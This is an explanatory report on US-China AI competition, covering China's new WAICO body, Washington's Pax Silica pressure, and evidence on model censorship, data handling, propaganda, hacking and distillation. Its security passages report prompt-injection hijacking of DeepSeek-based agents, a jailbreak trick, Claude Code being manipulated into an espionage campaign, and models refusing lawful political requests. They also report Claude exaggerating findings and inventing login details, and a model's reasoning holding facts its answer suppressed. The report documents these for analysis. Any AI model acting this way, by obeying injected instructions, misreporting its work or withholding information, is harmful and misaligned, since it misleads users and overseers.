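India took a side despite its role as host. That same month it joined Pax Silica, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. Washington launched the group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI among countries it trusts.

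### China founds its own organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate body, a world AI cooperation organisation, at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026 Chinese officials were "stepping up preparations", according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

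On 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in the city. It is therefore not a UN agency, though its founders promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

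The clearest description of how it works comes from SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written by a project that represents European standards bodies in China. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups, and any state may apply to join. SESEC mentions no power to inspect companies, license models or punish a member, and the founders were still settling who would lead the organisation. It has three priorities:

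- building AI capacity through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source projects
- helping the UN to play a larger role, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact

This list does not include writing rules, although Ma said in 2025 that the body would begin with guidelines. WAICO could still influence rules, because officials who train on Chinese systems, and ministries that install them, will probably find Chinese technical standards the easiest to follow. Washington hopes its full-stack exports will have the same effect. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

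Some supporters of China see this dependence as an advantage. HK01's *硬槓美國AI霸權*, a Hong Kong commentary in favour of the organisation, predicts that developing countries will come to rely on China's AI industry, technical standards and system of governance, and compares the approach to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. This is close to the dependence that Vance had warned of in Paris, but the writer thinks poorer countries will gain from it.

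Eight more countries had joined by early August, and the table follows SESEC's list.

| Region | Founding members, 16 July 2026 | Joined by early August |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (SESEC includes Russia here) | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, China, Pakistan, Oman, Myanmar, Laos, Cambodia, Malaysia, Indonesia | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
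| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Five of the later members signed at one ceremony on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). ChinaTechNews, citing the South China Morning Post, counted 38 members on 19 August.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that the first 37 members held nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the population is closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that share. The membership is still politically varied. Several members are democracies, and Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya are not Chinese satellites.

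The United States, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union stayed out of WAICO. India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico are not on the list either. HK01 attributes the absence of the richer countries to fear of American retaliation and to real differences over how to develop and govern AI. It offers no evidence for the fear, but the American letter described below makes it more plausible. As a result, WAICO includes none of the governments that oversee the leading AI developers, apart from China's.

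Guterres attended the signing, and at the conference the next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Chinese state media presented his attendance as approval. His remarks support cooperation among developing countries, but they also support the UN, where every nation already has a seat.

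Beijing's diplomats had argued for a year that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, so founding WAICO outside it was awkward. They can reply that WAICO is open to any state and that helping the UN is one of its three priorities. China also had a practical reason to want a separate organisation. It hosts WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai and chose the starting text, whereas at the UN it must bargain over wording with the United States and Europe.

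### Washington asks its partners to choose

The United States responded by trying to make membership of Pax Silica exclusive. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI opportunities in June. Some were members of Pax Silica, and others had only expressed interest in working with Washington. The drafters urged them to "choose deliberately" and wrote, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. They added that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

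They did not name WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The letter was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The letter is evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but it does not prove that the United States had threatened anyone.

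The argument for exclusivity is strongest on supply chains. Pax Silica members discuss investment, chips, minerals and export controls, and Washington has reason to worry that a member with close ties to Beijing could pass on plans or equipment. But a country could probably keep American chips secure and still send civil servants to a training course in Shanghai. WAICO's published priorities do not require members to refuse American technology.

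The draft is also in tension with what Kratsios told the Security Council, where he defended national independence against centralised control. A demand to leave other organisations restricts a government's choices in a way that an invitation to buy American technology does not. The Trump administration could answer that a voluntary club may set its own conditions and that any member is free to leave. Beijing similarly says that nobody has to join WAICO.

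China's embassy in Washington said that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances". *US AI take‑sides draft fuels tech split, a futile geopolitical gamble*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, quoted a Chinese trade scholar, Li Yong, who accused Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market. President Lee had warned the Security Council of a "silicon curtain". He was concerned that a wide gap in technology would deepen inequality between countries, whichever government caused it.

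Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups. It entered Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Its government hoped the American group would bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI. He also proposed a regional office for it in Kazakhstan, according to a machine-written summary by Caixin Global.

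Kazakhstan borders China and has large reserves of the critical minerals that Pax Silica aims to secure. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan for joining WAICO, the United States would lose a supplier and give China a better chance of buying those minerals. Other members with less to sell would have less bargaining power.

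## What evidence stands behind the accusations of surveillance, censorship and weaponised AI?

Vance offered no evidence in Paris for his charges of censorship, spying and theft, but researchers, companies and government agencies have published evidence on all of them, much of it about DeepSeek. The evidence varies in quality, partly because the charges need different kinds of proof. Anyone can test a chatbot for censorship by asking it about the Tiananmen Square massacre, but outsiders can't check a claim of theft that relies on OpenAI's server logs.

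| Claim | Public evidence | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models censor political subjects | Strong | The models, many of which anyone can download |
| DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China | Strong | The privacy policy, network traffic, regulators' findings |
| The Chinese state reads that data | Weak | Almost nothing |
| Groups linked to China use AI for propaganda | Fairly strong | Published posts, but not the chat logs behind them |
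| A Chinese state group used AI to run a hacking campaign | Moderate | Very little beyond one company's account |
| Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models | Fairly strong that it happened, weak on how much it helped | Very little |
| Chinese police use AI to watch citizens | Strong | Procurement records and a police app |

### Censorship inside Chinese models

Beijing openly requires political limits on chatbots, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia. Since November 2025, according to the same paper, a national standard has built on TC260's 2024 requirements. Developers must submit a test of 2,000 questions and keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. Researchers have therefore concentrated on how much the limits change chatbots' answers and whether they affect users outside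 China.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models, four of them Chinese, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They chose subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media or Wikipedia, or that Human Rights Watch had covered. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

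A model might refuse such questions because its developer trained it on China's censored internet, without anyone adding further limits. If this were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should have answered much more freely in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference was small compared with the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering questions. The study cautions that its comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

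Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled test by changing little except the place names. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the Chinese versions, 24% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the invented ones. Moonshot's Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

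The Chinese models also refused about 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This fits earlier research that found Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. However, the models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking anyone to organise. Developers may restrict more than the state does because wrongly answering a request would harm them more than refusing one unnecessarily.

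Liu and colleagues also found a weaker version of the pattern in American models, which refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. When they compared political requests with other harmful requests, they found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models. The evidence that Chinese models are specifically sensitive about China is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are more restrictive about politics everywhere.

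American politicians often quote larger numbers. In April 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that DeepSeek altered or suppressed up to 85% of its responses to suit the Party (cited in Taipei Times, 2025). In September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals from July to September and found that DeepSeek refused fewer than 3% of the questions. The three results are compatible because the testers asked different questions and counted different things.

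| Source | Subjects | What the testers counted | DeepSeek's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong, human rights | Altered or suppressed answers | Up to 85% |
| Pan and Xu | Chinese politics, in Chinese | Refusals | About 36% |
| CAISI | Chinese history and politics | Misleading Party talking points | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese |
| *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* | A wide range of social issues | Refusals | 2.5% in English, 2.7% in Chinese |

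The committee's 85% figure matches the result of a test that Promptfoo, an American software company, published in January 2025. Promptfoo wrote 1,360 prompts on subjects that Beijing censors, and DeepSeek refused about 85% of them. The result is useful evidence of how DeepSeek treats those subjects, but the model rarely refuses ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a tax calculation.

The table's percentages are for DeepSeek's V3.1 model, as reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). CAISI's figure of "four times" is relative, and most of V3.1's answers to the 190 questions did not contain the misleading talking points CAISI was looking for. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI exports, and Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign AI was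 "dangerous and shortsighted". Lutnick's interest in the result is a reason to check it, and independent academics have found the same general pattern.

Chinese models also differ from one another. In a side test in *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1 model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. But counting refusals can miss a model that readily gives the official line. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a ten-question test on Taiwan's status, all six Chinese models failed, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek's R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English. R1's written reasoning included a reminder to convey the "One China principle" accurately. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics and found cases where its reasoning included facts that its answer left out.

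Refusals can also have causes other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how Chinese, Russian, European and American models answered questions about political figures. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but every model refused some questions, sometimes because the model did not recognise the name.

The effects reach users who are not asking about China. In April 2026, CEIAS put the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models. Asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia and moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first explained that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. On the ten worst-affected topics, China-related content displaced much of the answer in 24% of English-language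 responses and 59% of Chinese-language ones. CEIAS asked each question only once and used an American model, Anthropic's Claude, to score the answers. It also reached the models through a service that passes questions to various hosting companies, so the developers' own apps might give different results.

In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers also varied by language. They matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI also said that DeepSeek's R1-0528, released that May, was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had tested newer models by then, so it is hard to accept the CNAS (2026) statement that alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model", or the similar claim in Just Security. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had no section on censorship.

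Vance's warning to foreign buyers raises the question of whether censorship survives when someone downloads a model and adapts it. The R1 study found that censorship remained when researchers ran the model on their own machines. Further training may remove it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test by CTGT, a San Francisco company that trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models and could not explain why the censorship did not carry over. It also sells customised models, although it says those contain nothing Chinese.

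### DeepSeek's users and the Chinese state

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, made a more serious accusation, that the app sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the US government designates as a Chinese military company.

DeepSeek stated in its own privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China, so that part of the accusation is not in dispute. The link to China Mobile came to light two months before the committee reported, when Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, found code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to the operator. Experts consulted by the Associated Press confirmed the code was there, but neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America.

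Unlike American lawmakers, South Korea's privacy regulator could demand answers from DeepSeek. In April 2025 it found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it used the subsidiary's services to improve security and had stopped sending the prompts that month. The regulator established a breach of privacy but did not show that any Chinese government agency had received the data.

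In February, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry answered the general charge by saying that the government had never required, and would never require, companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. That promise covers only illegal collection and storage. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so an official could request a user's conversations without breaking the promise.

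That is evidence of what the state could do. A senior State Department official made a claim about what it has done in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with them. The official spoke anonymously and did not publish proof. The US government can also compel American companies to hand over foreigners' messages, under Section 702 of its foreign intelligence law. A court reviews the procedures each year but does not approve each foreign target.

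Other parts of the case against DeepSeek concern weak security. CAISI had models act as agents in a simulated workplace and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are bad for anyone who builds a product on DeepSeek, and criminals of any nationality could exploit them, but they are evidence of carelessness or haste, not of weaponised AI.

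The results are also dated. CAISI released them in September 2025, but CNAS still used the 12-times figure in June 2026 to describe DeepSeek-based agents in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked that Chinese model, which was probably more resistant than other open-weight models but less so than the closed American ones.

The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, according to a summary by CEIAS. Mentioning that the code was for use in Tibet, for example, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to half. This could be sabotage, or a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words, which can also affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended it. American officials also fear that Chinese models contain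 hidden backdoors for stealing information, but Albergotti writes that nobody has established this with solid evidence. Beijing has made a similar allegation about Nvidia's chips.

### Propaganda and hacking

OpenAI published several reports in 2025 on accounts it had banned. In February it described users, apparently in China, who asked ChatGPT to help debug and promote a tool for monitoring Western social media. The users said the tool found calls for protests about China and passed them to Chinese embassies and security agents. OpenAI could not confirm that the tool worked as they described. Another group used ChatGPT to write Spanish articles critical of the United States, some of which appeared in Latin American newspapers. In June, OpenAI listed ten operations from several countries and traced four of them to China with varying confidence. Most had reached few real people.

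Outsiders can check that the public articles and social media posts exist and can sometimes link them to known networks, but they cannot see the prompts or account details that led OpenAI to suspect China. OpenAI also has a commercial interest. In March 2025 it told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and recommended restrictions on Chinese models. Still, OpenAI named operations from Russia, Iran and elsewhere in the same reports as the suspected Chinese ones, which makes it less likely that it was simply attacking a competitor's country.

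That August, researchers at Vanderbilt University presented leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy. The documents described profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and an AI system for creating lifelike online personas. GoLaxy denied the researchers' account. The documents contain plans and claims about past work but do not show that the company had run a campaign against Americans.

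In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) claimed that a group Anthropic called GTG-1002 had manipulated the company's Claude Code tool into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). SecureWorld (2025) reported that Claude had carried out 80–90% of the operation, while humans made the main decisions, and that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

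Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded. It also admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic would probably have left that out if it were only trying to advertise Claude's power.

Independent security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers, or its reasons for blaming the Chinese state. Without them, nobody outside the company and the agencies it informed could test either the 80–90% figure or the attribution. Anthropic had an interest in being believed, since it sells security tools and supports tighter chip controls on China. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. But Anthropic was also admitting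 that hackers had misused its own product for espionage. The Chinese government said that it opposed hacking and rejected the accusation as lacking evidence, which was a fair criticism of what Anthropic had published, though Beijing offered no evidence of its own.

The hackers used an American model, which fits what testers have found about the two countries' systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. By the summer of 2026, a group that wanted to avoid being watched by an American company could therefore have used an open Chinese model, though a less capable one.

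### China's accusations against the United States

China has also accused the United States of cyberattacks. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people who they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. In October, China's Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had spent years breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, using 42 specialised tools. Chinese communications, finance and power networks depend on accurate time, so a successful attack could seriously disrupt them.

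The Harbin police offered little evidence that a foreign expert could test. The time centre case is better documented, because China's computer emergency response centre published a technical account of the attack's tools and sequence. The attribution to the US still rests on a government agency with an obvious interest in the case. The US embassy did not directly answer the charge, and accused China of being the most active cyber threat to American networks.

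An earlier case weakens Beijing's credibility. In 2024 another Chinese agency claimed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state, was an American invention. Two foreign security firms whose research the agency cited said it had misrepresented their findings.

The general claim that the United States hacks Chinese targets is nonetheless well supported. In 2014, the New York Times and Der Spiegel published evidence from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. That evidence is stronger than anything Beijing has released since. Reuters also reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic. These cases weaken any American suggestion that only authoritarian states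 spy or spread propaganda online, but they did not involve generative AI and do not refute what OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

### Distillation and theft

When American companies complain of theft, they mostly mean distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without breaking into anything or copying the stronger model's weights. Developers commonly distil their own models to produce smaller, cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing products.

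OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation linked to DeepSeek. Three months later the House committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee relied heavily on a statement from OpenAI that DeepSeek employees had got around its protections to extract its models' reasoning. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) noted that experts disagreed about how DeepSeek had trained its model. The evidence also did not establish that the distillation was unlawful, since breaking a company's terms of service is not necessarily a crime.

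DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when Nature published its paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's reviewers, said he could not be certain that DeepSeek was right, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that its method was good enough without OpenAI's data.

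The most detailed allegations came from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company American politicians accuse most often. Anthropic also said DeepSeek had used Claude to replace politically sensitive answers with ones Chinese censors would accept, which, if true, means an American model's output helped train a Chinese model in censorship.

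In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing called the charge groundless. That month Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-allied think tank, testified to the House committee that independent reporting had corroborated the claims about DeepSeek. He also cited the committee's own 2025 report, but repeating the committee's findings to it adds no evidence. The underlying records are still the private logs of companies that compete with the accused.

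These logs could prove that the exchanges took place, but not how much they improved a Chinese model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and only the Chinese companies have the data to do so. It is also increasingly difficult to say whose work is in a model. Albergotti reports that the American coding company Cursor built one of its products on Moonshot's Kimi. CTGT distilled a DeepSeek model for its experiment. Companies may adapt open-weight models where their licences allow it, an important difference from creating thousands of false accounts.

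Vance also linked theft to military use. In one well-documented case, no theft was needed. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers connected to China's army had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, to process military intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to prevent it.

### Police surveillance in China

The evidence that Chinese authorities use AI to watch their own citizens is older and more varied than the evidence about chatbots. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by police in Xinjiang, the region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The app connected to a system that collected data on people and flagged some for investigation, even for using too much electricity. Outsiders could examine the app's code, so the finding did not depend on witnesses.

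*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched government contracts for facial recognition across China with records of local protests. It found that local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and that later unrest was lower where they had bought it. The contracts do not record how officers used the cameras, but the pattern is hard to explain as ordinary crime prevention.

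In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs with police records. OpenAI did not show that anyone had built the system.

Beijing says its security measures in Xinjiang are lawful and aimed at terrorism. An Associated Press investigation in September 2025 found that several American companies, including IBM and Dell, had sold technology that Chinese police used to build their surveillance systems.

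### American surveillance and the Anthropic dispute

The US government also uses AI for surveillance. In 2025 its immigration agency paid the data analysis company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation. Its officers also used a phone app to identify people by their faces. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. American journalists, courts and legislators can and do challenge these programmes openly, but the people affected, particularly non-citizens, may find out about them too late.

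In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces acted within the law. Amodei argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst would need a very long time to combine such records for millions of people, but an AI system might do it quickly.

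On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for suppliers through which an adversary could commit sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and, after public criticism, added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures and found that they looked like retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

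Anthropic had a commercial interest in its reputation for caution, and the Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a supplier might switch off a tool during a war. More important for the comparison with China, the company could refuse in public, and a judge could rule against the president. No Chinese AI company is known to have refused police or military work and taken the government to court over it.

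But the exception Anthropic defended applied to surveillance inside the United States. Amodei said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the exception would not protect a person in Shanghai or Berlin.

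## What has China delivered on open-source AI and help for developing countries?

When Guo Jiakun answered Vance's Paris speech, he said that China wanted AI technology to be open source and had helped developing countries build capacity. Chinese companies have released many powerful models since January 2025, and developers use them heavily. Because these models are public, outsiders can check the open-source claim fairly easily. The claim about developing countries is harder to check, because the government has announced plans but given few figures for them.

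### What Chinese companies released

DeepSeek published its R1 model three weeks before the Paris summit, and its rivals soon followed. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organisations that were releasing powerful models openly, and compares four model families in detail.

| Model | First release | Parameters in the largest version | Parameters in use at a time | Licence |
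|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell software, provided they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but also permits use of the developer's patents. Moonshot added a condition that companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. These terms were looser than those the same companies had offered a few months earlier. In 2024 Alibaba restricted some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of its V3 model.

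The largest of these models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each piece of text. R1 uses about 5% of its parameters at a time, which greatly reduces computation, but the computer must still hold all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, R1 needs about 671 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a ministry would need at least nine to run the full model on its own machines. The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters and would fit on a phone.

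The companies published their models' weights, design and code, along with technical reports, but not the training data, which few leading developers anywhere release. Without the data, outsiders cannot confirm DeepSeek's account of how OpenAI's outputs got into R1, or see which political material a developer removed before training. The models are therefore not open source in the strict sense, although users have most of what they need to run or adapt them.

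The releases continued into 2026 with DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had argued strongly for closed models, began publishing weights in June 2025.

### How much developers use them

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads.

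They also counted derivatives, models that developers make by adapting an existing one. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in fourteen months. This share covers only the ten most-used open models each month and leaves out closed models such as ChatGPT, so it does not mean that most people who use AI use a Chinese model.

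Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because automated software may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a bank with a million customers may download a large model once. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Compared only with models of similar size, two large American models, from OpenAI and Nvidia, were far more popular than usual, and DeepSeek's V3.2 was less popular than usual. Much of the Chinese lead therefore comes from small Qwen models.

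Published figures for Qwen differ a good deal, mostly because they count different things.

| What they counted | Who counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Qwen language models from Hugging Face up to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 942 million |
| Downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face in 2026, up to mid-August | Hugging Face | About 2.05 billion |
| Downloads of Qwen models | Press reports of Alibaba's total | Over 3 billion |
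| Derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| Derivatives of Qwen | Alibaba | Over 300,000 |

The figure of 3 billion downloads is the most likely to mislead. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qwen reached it in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade promotion body, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the Hugging Face figures better. Alibaba also counts about twice as many derivatives as the Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Even on the lower counts, Qwen is well ahead of Google's models, which had 418 million downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, and Meta's, which had 227 million.

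These statistics group models by where the developer is based, so they don't measure where the models are used. The evidence on users is piecemeal. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, that Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in the region, and that American companies have widely adopted Chinese models. Rai adds that Alibaba offers Qwen to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud. These reports show that Chinese models are available to developing countries, but not how many hospitals, schools or ministries there rely on them.

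### Why a company gives its weights away

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives two reasons for Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A company short of chips must choose between answering its users and training its next model, and publishing the weights eases the problem because other companies can run the model on their own chips. Publishing also brings publicity, which helps a start-up attract investors and engineers, though the developer loses some fees. If Webster is right, American chip controls encouraged some of the open models that now compete with American companies.

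Commercial interests, as well as scarce chips, help explain China's open releases. Alibaba runs the country's largest cloud business and gains when companies that adopt Qwen rent its computers to run it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's strategy as making Qwen a general foundation for others to build on, in many sizes and for many tasks. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no such cloud business and have to work with other providers. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is still unclear how profitable either approach will be.

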